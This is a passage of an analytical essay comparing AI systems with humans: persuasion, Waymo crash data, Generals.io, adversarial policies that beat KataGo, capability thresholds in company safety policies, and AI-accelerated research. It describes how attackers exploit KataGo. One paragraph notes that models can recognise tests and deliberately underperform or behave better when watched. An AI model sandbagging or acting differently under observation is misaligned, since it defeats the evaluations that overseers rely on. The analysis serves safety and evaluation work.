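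Results for behavior were similar. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, and 18 canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by 7 pence. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

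The title of the November 2026 version limits the claim to text-based dialogue, and the evidence supports it within that limit. In text chats between strangers lasting about 15 minutes, AI models from 2025 and early 2026 changed policy attitudes more, on average, than any of the human groups tested. The comparison did not cover speech, in-person meetings, or persuasion by a friend or family doctor. No one could paste in text, a rule meant to keep AI-written messages out of the human conversations. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers might do better.

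### Driverless taxis and the average mile

Driving comparisons rely on records of ordinary use, because nobody has randomly assigned trips to human and automated drivers on a large scale. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

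Comparing crash counts for automated and human-driven cars was difficult because US federal rules require companies to report even slight contacts involving automated cars, whereas the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the written account of each automated-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of crashes involving highly automated vehicles met that standard, even when doubtful cases were included.

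Errors in that judgment could make Waymo look safer than it is, since the companies write the accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar rule to crashes of automated driving systems (ADS). The model classified 46% of the crashes for which the federal record named a police agency as not reportable, because the written account never mentioned a reason to report them. If Teoh and colleagues also missed 46% of reportable crashes, Waymo's true crash rate would be 0.32/0.54, or about 60%, of the human rate, which is still about 40% lower.

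The human reference group is everyone who drives in those areas, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers overall, and injury claims 92% lower. Compared only with drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

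The injury result rests on only two injury claims, but that small count still supports a large reduction. A 92% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25 claims. At 95% confidence, a count of two is compatible with a long-run average of up to about seven, which would still be around 70% below the human figure.

Deaths are too rare to support the same argument. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) cites a rate of one death per 108 million miles for human driving in California. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, and at that rate human drivers would have had about two deaths over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16% chance of having none. So even zero deaths by then would not have established that Waymo's death rate was lower, although its fewer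 injuries make that likely.

The average may not transfer to new places either. More than 90% of the 116 million miles in Jang's insurance paper come from three metropolitan areas. Another city can have different weather, junctions and pedestrians, and each software update changes the driver. For the four cities with a record, Jang's model gives the city's own crash history a weight of only 12% to 46%, and the rest of the weight goes to the average across cities.

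The driving claim holds up well under the average criterion, weighted by miles. Waymo's driverless cars have crashed less per mile than human drivers in the places where they have operated. This result does not extend to other companies' cars, and people could still drive better in some conditions despite Waymo's lower average.

### Dusk and turns

Abdel-Aty and Ding seem to have found two such conditions. They report that the odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high for automated cars as for human drivers at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as high in turns.

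These numbers do not measure the risk of driving at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding took 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California and matched each with five crashes of human-driven cars at a similar place and time. Since every car in the analysis had crashed, the method can show only whether dusk is more common among the automated cars' crashes than among the humans'. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose both sides drive the same distance in each kind of light:

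| | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Crashes at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 84 |
| Automated cars | 3 | 12 |

The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are 3/12 for the automated cars and 4/84 for the humans, a ratio of 5.25. The automated cars still had fewer crashes than the humans in both lighting conditions. The ratio is high because their advantage was smaller at dawn and dusk.

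Automated vehicles might also actually be worse than humans at dawn or dusk. In the study's full data, 4.9% of human drivers' crashes happened at those times. If that share applied where Waymo operates, and if Waymo's overall crash rate is 68% lower than humans', an odds ratio of 5.25 would imply 39% more crashes than humans at dawn or dusk. The bottom of the ratio's 95% interval, 2.55, would imply 24% fewer. This calculation combines different fleets and periods, so it is only a rough guide. But it means that automated vehicles could crash much less than humans on average and still crash either more or less at dawn or dusk.

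The result for dusk is open to doubt. In the full data, which also cover cars with driver assistance, 3.5% of automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. Because the study matched crashes by time of day, some of the remaining difference may come from how company and police reports describe the light. The California cases also end in June 2023, and the data include crashes that happened while a person was driving the automated car.

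The turning result appears to conflict with Jang's analysis of crash types. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large, depending on the criteria for counting crashes.

Jang warns that the two results are not directly comparable. Abdel-Aty and Ding estimated odds within matched settings, while Jang compared the overall mix of crash types. Jang also used only data from driverless operation from 2021 to 2024, tried to restrict both sides of the comparison to crashes the police would hear about, and separated turns across a path from other turns. Jang's further reason, that the earlier data included driver-assistance cars, is weaker because it applies to the full set of 2,100 crashes but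 not to the 548 used to estimate the odds ratios.

Both findings could be right. A driverless car might be very good at avoiding an oncoming driver who turns left in front of it, and still be the car making the turn in an unusually large share of its few crashes. Jang's finding is also uncertain, because no one can confirm from the federal records how accurately the language model identified turns across a path.

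Neither study measures a crash rate, but combining Jang's shares with Waymo's overall rate gives a rough estimate. For turns across a path, multiplying 0.32 by 0.23 gives 7% of the human rate, and multiplying 0.32 by 0.46 gives 15%. This agrees in direction with a study of 56.7 million Waymo miles, cited by Jang, in which the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

Settling the matter would take the miles driven at dusk and the number of turns made, for driverless cars and for people in the same places, along with crash records that use the same reporting threshold for both. Getting these data is a bigger obstacle than the number of crashes. If driverless cars halve the crash rate at dusk, a tester would have about a 90% chance of showing that they are better once they had driven a distance at dusk in which human drivers would be expected to have roughly 30 crashes.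 Teoh and colleagues call for better national data on crashes and mileage, partly because reading crash accounts one at a time will become impractical as fleets grow.

### Four records in Generals.io

Games avoid many of these problems, because the score is clear and both sides play under the same rules. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play an online strategy game. Two players try to capture each other's base, and each sees only the area near their own territory. The program learned by playing against itself for seven days on four graphics processors. It then competed on the game's public ladder for two months without further training, at the normal pace of one move every half second.

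Straka and colleagues state exactly what they mean by "superhuman", which few such claims do. They point to four records:

- The program came first in all ten weekly standings during the two months.
- It also came first when they recalculated all players' ratings from 173,776 ranked games, under each of six rating settings.
- It won 82.5% of its own 1,147 rated games, including 69.6% of those against people in the top rating band.
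- It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

The ten standings all come from one long run of results, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be, as Straka and colleagues acknowledge. The recalculated ratings are stronger evidence. Under five of the six settings, the chance that any regular player deserved at least as high a rating was 3% or less. Under the sixth, which reflects only about the last ten games, the chance was 11%, or 25% with occasional players included.

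The head-to-head results are the most direct evidence. The 32–18 record is only just convincing, because the lower limit for the program's true win rate is 51%. Against the player the community regards as the best ever, the lower limit is 68%.

All four records concern ratings and win rates. The program lost 192 of its 1,069 games against humans in the two months, so it would not count as superhuman under a definition that requires it to win every game. Some of these losses may be due to luck, because players have to guess what they cannot see. The program won 73.8% of its games against the best player, and at that rate it would win about 92% of best-of-seven matches against them.

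The evidence supports the claim that this program was the strongest player on the two-player ladder and was better on average than each of the two best humans. The claim has not been extended to the game's team and free-for-all versions. None of the four records comes from games against an opponent trained specifically to beat this program. The 256 games against one top player offer some reassurance, because someone who plays an unchanging program that often has time to look for a weakness. In Go, however, people practiced against a superhuman program for years without finding a weakness that turned out to be enormous.

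### The Go program that loses to a bad player

KataGo is a freely available Go program that enthusiasts and professionals have used as a training partner since 2019. With enough search it is far stronger than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues built a program that beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Go programs of this kind normally learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained theirs only against a fixed version of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a simple rule that blocked the trick in all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the training, and the new version found a more serious weakness in KataGo.

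It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Training this version took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The exploiting program is bad enough at Go that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. No rating can represent this cycle. Ratings calculated only from the games between the two programs would place the exploiting program more than 600 points above KataGo.

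Letting KataGo search for longer helps, but not enough. A Go program's visits are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The exploiting program could practice against an exact copy of its opponent, which human players can't do, but a person can use the same trick without that access. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs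 in the same way.

### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions containing such rings, and the original exploit soon stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others by training new programs to exploit each repaired version. The table also includes earlier results from Wang and colleagues and a figure for heavier search from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

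| Version of the Go program | Exploiting program's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the ring repair | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same version with more search | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo in May 2024, with newer exploits added to its training | 56% | 65,536 |
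| A version trained through nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

To repair the program, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker to beat it and training it to beat the attacker. The final version defeated all the earlier attackers but lost 42% of its games to the last one. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 visits and only 4% when it used 4,096, so the training made exploits harder to carry out.

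Most Go programs use a neural network that analyzes the board in small patches, which might make it difficult to recognize a large ring. To test whether this caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues built a strong program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program had the same weakness. They suspect the cause is training only through self-play, because a program trained that way never meets an opponent who plays very differently.

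Training against known exploits also did not prevent new ones. One attacker learned an exploit unrelated to rings, which made the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The published win rates are more than two years old, and KataGo has changed since then. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their tasks, used version 1.18.2 of the KataGo engine in September 2026. The 56% result therefore applies to the May 2024 network, and a current one might be easier or harder to exploit.

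### When an opponent chooses the conditions

An AI system's average result against ordinary opponents doesn't reliably predict how it will do when the opponent chooses the conditions. Suppose a Go program wins 99.9% of games against ordinary players but only 3% against players who know an exploit. If one opponent in a thousand knows the exploit, the program still wins 99.8% of its games, and its rating barely reflects the weakness. If someone offers a large prize for beating it, most challengers will learn the exploit, and its win rate will fall toward 3%.

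In terms of the weighted mean difference, an opponent who can choose the condition will put all the weight on the one where the system's lead is smallest:

lead against such an opponent = the smallest of (a₁ − h₁), (a₂ − h₂), …

For the four invented systems, this changes the leads over humans as follows:

| | Average lead | Lead when the opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 17.5 | −10 |
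| System B | 12.5 | −5 |
| System C | 8.75 | −30 |
| System D | 4.25 | +2 |

Only D, which dominates humans condition by condition, stays ahead.

A tester has to search for weaknesses and report how thorough the search was, because an opponent may find a condition that is missing from any fixed list. No tester had thought to include rings of stones, and blocking the passing trick only led the next attacker to a better exploit. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring three things: whether the system makes losing mistakes that a human would not, how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker, and whether extra thinking time lets the system escape the attack.

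A useful report could then state that a program won at least 95% of its games against attackers trained with up to a tenth of its computing power, and describe the attackers' access to the program. If the attackers find no weakness, that is evidence only against weaknesses that a search of that size would probably find. The attackers also need to keep training after each repair. The original ring exploit won none of 50 games against a repaired KataGo, but a retrained version of the exploit could still beat it.

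How much this matters depends on whether anyone gains from the system's failure. On most trips nobody is trying to make a driverless taxi crash, so its record over ordinary miles is a reasonable guide to how it will perform on similar miles in the same cities. Political persuasion has opponents, and a campaign that cannot match a chatbot's typing can send canvassers to people's doors, where Hackenburg and colleagues did not test AI. The four records support calling the Generals.io program the strongest player on the ladder. To find out whether it is also hard to exploit, someone would have to train an attacker against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

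## What capability thresholds in safety policies should ask for

Someone who wants to misuse an AI system looks for the tasks it helps with most and can ignore the rest, much as the people who beat KataGo looked for the kind of position it plays worst. A company that sets a capability threshold therefore has to decide whether high capability in one area is enough to require stronger safeguards.

### How current policies refer to human ability

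Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 8, 2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The policy specifies that this team has millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from top programs, and compares it with a team limited to the best AI of 2023.

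"Significantly help" does not specify a criterion. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding alone and a 1% chance with a model, the expected number of successes rises from one to ten. Yet 99% of people still fail, and the average person's progress may hardly change. For misuse, the share of people who reach the level at which harm becomes possible matters more than the mean. If F is the CDF of people's progress, that share is 1 − F(x), with x just below that level.

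Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research. It is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. The first criterion comes close to requiring that AI be at least as good as people in every condition, since one essential task that only people could do would prevent full replacement. The second depends on total output, regardless of whether AI or people are better at each task.

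OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels in each area, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open new ones. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach Critical is with a "superhuman" research-scientist agent. The framework does not specify whether such an agent must beat the average scientist, the best one, or every scientist at every part of the job.

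The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines one critical level as the ability to fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any" most naturally means every such team, but it could be read more loosely to mean that one team is enough, in which case a system would reach the threshold much earlier.

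The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets no common human standard. For weapons and cyberattacks, it refers to significantly lower barriers for attackers or significantly greater impact, which implies a comparison between attackers with and without the model. Companies that sign the code define their own measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

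| Threshold | People in the comparison | Task and conditions | Criterion implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | The whole project, with the model's help | Open: average help, or help to a few |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A few hundred leading specialists | A well-resourced team's project, relative to 2023 AI | As good as a specialist wherever the team needs one |
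| Anthropic, AI research | All its research staff | The whole job, at up to five times the cost | At least as good in every essential task |
| Anthropic, AI research (second route) | The company without significant AI help | Pace of overall progress | Aggregate rate |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices | Known threats, relative to tools of 2021 | Open |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | Mid-career engineers | Assisting every researcher, relative to 2024 | Average effect |
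| OpenAI Critical, self-improvement | Research scientists | Research by a "superhuman" agent | Open |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | None | Attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Absolute |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Google's own AI research teams | A team's whole work, at comparable cost | Every team, or one |
| EU code, weapons and cyberattacks | Attackers | Barriers to entry and impact | Left to each company |

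Thresholds also have no effect on risks that the policy leaves out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion outside the framework, to be handled through other rules. The finding that AI models out-persuade elite debaters in text chats therefore doesn't meet any threshold in OpenAI's framework. Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code both cover harmful manipulation.

### One large advantage can be enough

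The novel-weapons threshold shows why a misuser may need an AI to be good at only one thing. A team with money and trained staff can do most of a project itself. An AI that supplies the one skill the team lacks could enable the team to succeed, even if the AI is worse than the team at everything else.

The four invented systems make the same point in numbers. If harm becomes possible once a system leads humans by 25 points in some condition, the trigger should be

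the largest of (a₁ − h₁), (a₂ − h₂), … is at least 25.

| | Largest lead | Leads by 25 somewhere | Average lead of at least 10 | Better everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | +40 | Yes | Yes (17.5) | No |
| System B | +30 | Yes | Yes (12.5) | No |
| System C | +55 | Yes | No (8.75) | No |
| System D | +5 | No | No (4.25) | Yes |

A trigger that required superiority everywhere would flag D, the only system that cannot do the harm, and miss the three that can. A trigger set at an average lead of 10 points would miss C, which has the largest single lead.

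A strict trigger would eventually fire for C if it kept improving, but it could be years late. If C gains 10 points a year in every condition, it first led humans by 25 points in condition 1 three years ago and will catch up with them in condition 4 three years from now, so the two triggers would fire six years apart.

"Humans" in this calculation should mean the people who might misuse the system, using the tools they already have. Comparing the AI with experts can give the wrong answer. Suppose a novice scores 10 on a dangerous task, an expert scores 70, and the novice scores 45 with the AI's help. The novice is still below expert level, but the AI has added 35 points, more than the 25-point increase that harm requires.

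Test results are uncertain, so a policy also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. It could require the tester to prove that a system leads by 25 points somewhere, or require the developer to prove that it does not lead by that much anywhere. The second rule is safer, and it gives the developer a reason to collect enough data. In a small test with a standard error of 15 points, the one-sided 95% upper limit on D's 5-point lead would be 29.7 points, so the test could not rule out a 25-point lead.

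Companies have already acted on this principle. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, after rating GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High.

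### When an AI replaces a human safeguard

A company might want AI to replace people in some safety work, such as reviewing code for sabotage, checking suspicious conversations and testing models for dangerous behavior. Someone trying to get past the AI would look for the cases it handles worst, so its smallest lead over people matters here, rather than its largest. Of the four systems, only D would qualify as a replacement.

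In this example, A, B and C are each capable enough in one condition to need safeguards, but too weak in another to serve as a safeguard. Neither problem would be visible in their averages, which are all above the humans'.

The developer should carry the burden of proof in both cases, but has to prove different things:

| | Releasing a system without extra safeguards | Replacing a human safeguard |
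|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | The lead is below 25 points in every condition | The system is no more than a small margin worse in any condition |
| Condition that decides | The system's strongest | The system's weakest |
| Result if the data are too few | The safeguards stay on | The humans stay |
| Misleading kind of test | One in which the system does worse than it could | One in which the system does better than in real use |

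Both proofs can use an intersection-union test.

The last row matters because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment. In the first kind of test, a model that deliberately held back would look safer than it is, and in the second, a model that worked harder under observation would look more reliable than it is. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance among the risks for which it is still developing tests.

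Adding an AI safeguard requires much less proof than replacing people with one. If human reviewers miss 20% of a certain kind of attack and an AI misses 60%, replacing the humans would triple the number of missed attacks. If both check every case, either can stop an attack, and their mistakes are independent, only 12% get through. The benefit shrinks if they tend to miss the same attacks, but adding the AI cannot increase the number missed unless the humans start to rely on it.

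Anthropic's policy includes a demanding comparison of this general kind. The company plans to improve its internal testing of safeguards until it finds potential jailbreaks (ways around a model's restrictions) better than all participants in its established bug bounty programs combined. Finding more jailbreaks would not by itself justify ending those programs. If the internal team found 60 and outsiders found 50, including 20 the team had missed, relying on the team alone would leave those 20 undiscovered. Anthropic's planned protections for known weapons also include bug bounties, so the policy does not rely on internal testing alone.

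### Would such a trigger fire all the time?

The proposed trigger covers only a short list of dangerous tasks, chosen in advance, and requires a lead large enough to make harm possible. A rule that responded to any advantage in any condition would apply to almost all software, and people would soon ignore it. Calculators, for example, have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but they would not meet the proposed trigger because arithmetic would not be on the list.

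Chance is a more serious source of false alarms. If a system performs exactly as well as humans in each of ten conditions, and each measured lead has a standard error of 10 points, the chance that at least one measured lead reaches 25 points is about 6%. With forty conditions it is about 22%. Under the stricter rule, the developer must rule out a 25-point lead in every condition, and this harmless system would fail about 89% of the time with ten conditions.

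Collecting about four times as many scores can fix this by halving the standard error to 5 points, which cuts the last figure from 89% to about 0.4%. Testers could also start with a small test in every condition and collect more data only where the first results are inconclusive, as long as they plan in advance for analyzing the data more than once.

How much a false alarm costs a company depends on what the company must do next. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Pausing because of one noisy result would be expensive, so a company with such a rule has a reason to set its threshold high. Assessing the system more closely instead would cost far less and could begin earlier.

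Google DeepMind added a stage of this kind in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes tracked capability levels, which lead to an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's policy likewise suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

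Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose an "any" rule for deciding who may use a system. They rate the system on four axes: capability, autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest tier it reaches on any axis determines who may use it. A developer could not put a system in the most open tier by calling it educational if it could act for long periods with little supervision. The rule seems right for preventing such evasion, but each added axis makes it more likely that a harmless system will be tightly restricted, so regulators would need a quick way to correct mistakes.

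An "any condition" trigger also becomes uninformative once every new model sets it off, but that is no reason to remove it if the danger remains. The safeguards can become standard, and the company can test for the next level up, as Anthropic's two weapons thresholds and OpenAI's High and Critical levels allow.

### Thresholds without a human comparison

A policy could avoid many of these difficulties by defining thresholds without comparing models to people. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity does this by describing attacks that a model can carry out on well-defended systems without human intervention. Such a threshold doesn't require evaluators to decide which hackers to recruit or how much to pay them, and it still works after AI has overtaken every human expert.

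The simplest absolute measure is the amount of computation used in training. Toh and Jain note that the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can calculate this number before training begins. But better algorithms let later models do more with the same computation, so models at the threshold become more capable over time. Toh and Jain would use training computation only to set a minimum tier, and let tests of dangerous capabilities decide the most important cases.

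Absolute tests of ability also have limits. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its most concrete task-based evaluations of AI research had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements in its models. A test on which every new model scores close to 100% can show that a model has passed a threshold, but not by how much.

Comparisons with humans also matter when choosing where to set the threshold. A model that can complete a harmful task adds little danger if millions of people can already do it with a search engine, but a lot if only a few hundred can. Policies should probably define the threshold by a harmful result, such as completing a specified attack, and use evidence about what people can already do to decide which results are worth guarding against.

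The date of that evidence matters. If each new model gives novices 8 points more help than the one before, five releases add 40 points even though no single release adds 25. A baseline updated with every release would show only the latest 8 points, so the fixed dates in the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds are useful.

A company may reasonably reply that withholding its model achieves little if a rival's model already offers the same help. That argument concerns the effect of one release, while a fixed baseline measures the danger from AI as a whole. Anthropic's policy separates the two questions by requiring its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report if the risk posed by other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

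### Beating virologists on a test and helping novices in a laboratory

The weapons thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, but the easiest evidence to collect comes from question-and-answer tests. Götting and colleagues (2025) built one of the best known, the *Virology Capabilities Test*, whose 322 questions cover practical problems in laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions matched to each of them.

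This is strong evidence that the model outperforms typical specialists, because each expert had the advantage of a familiar field. About one in twenty experts still did at least as well as the model. The more important limitation for a safety policy is that the test only measures who gives better answers. A novice using the model would still have to ask the right questions, recognize mistakes and carry out the work by hand.

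*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial that measured that directly in the summer of 2025. Over several weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. About four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with about five without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

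The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. On one of them, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether this result is reassuring depends on the burden of proof. The trial did not show that AI helps, so it would not trigger a threshold that required proof of help. But the interval includes more than a doubling of the success rate, so the trial also would not satisfy a policy that required the developer to rule out an increase that large. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and those from late 2026 are far more capable.

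AI made a much larger difference when novices worked at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't get all the help the models could give.

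A high score on an expert test is therefore a good early warning but a poor measure of how much a model helps people in a laboratory. o3 outscored virologists on such a test, but this does not show that novices could do a virologist's work. Waiting for a trial to prove a large effect before adding safeguards would also be wrong, because a trial takes months to run and report, and by then the models it tested are out of date. A policy can use the test to decide when to add provisional safeguards and the trial to decide whether to keep them.

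### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling for it to apply.

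The decision shows how much earlier an aggregate trigger can fire than a strict one. The day before, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. If full replacement had been the only way to meet the threshold, the model would not have met it. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

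Doubling the rate of progress is a high bar. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce that. Since computing power grows at its usual pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that experiments and labor matter equally, so this would take four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because further improvements become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

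By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is much easier to reach. If a good assistant doubled every researcher's output, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast (√2). If algorithms normally account for half of overall progress, overall progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast. Two companies could therefore announce very different speed-ups as "reaching the threshold".

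The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's internal capabilities index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

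An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out. A threshold that required proof of a doubling would not have been met, but one that applied unless the company could rule out a doubling would have been. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", does not specify a required level of confidence, so it is unclear which standard applies.

The same ambiguity affected an earlier decision. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward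 thinking it had not. With estimates this uncertain, the difference between 1.97 and 2 should not decide whether a company strengthens its safeguards.

METR's finding is also narrower than the threshold, which refers to AI capabilities in aggregate. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how far the result extends to more complex real-world work. Progress on such work could be slower. But well-specified tasks make up enough of AI research that a doubling there is a good reason to act early.

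Acting on expectations makes sense for this threshold because the evidence arrives late. By the time a faster trend appears in test results, the research that caused it is finished, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it once identified a significant acceleration only afterward. Forecasts can also be wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

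Outsiders cannot yet check Anthropic's forecast. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The filing does not specify which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. Meeting the threshold should make outside checks easier, because Anthropic's policy now requires at least one outside reviewer for any risk report that covers models past the threshold and whose public version omits important information. The reviewer must see the report with only legally necessary redactions and publish an assessment of its reasoning.

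## What outperforming humans implies about risk

Company thresholds determine when a developer must act. Broader arguments about AI risk often start from the same test results but end with a prediction about what AI will do to people. Four common arguments each depend on a different premise:

| Conclusion | Premise it needs | Result people often cite | What that result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
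| People can't check AI's work | AI is so much better at the work in question that checkers miss its errors | AI has the higher average over many subjects | The particular work, and how hard it is to check |
| AI will replace workers | A higher average value after costs, across the tasks of a job | AI beats experts at one task | The other tasks, and the price |
| AI is the safer choice | No serious weak condition | Fewer accidents on average | Who gets hurt, and how many at once |
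| AI could overpower humanity | Superiority over organized groups with tools | AI beats the best individual | Teamwork, resources and access |

### Work that people cannot check

An AI with the highest average over a hundred subjects may still be easy to supervise in the subjects where people are better, so the argument has to be about the specific work being checked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and gets harder as the gap in capability widens.

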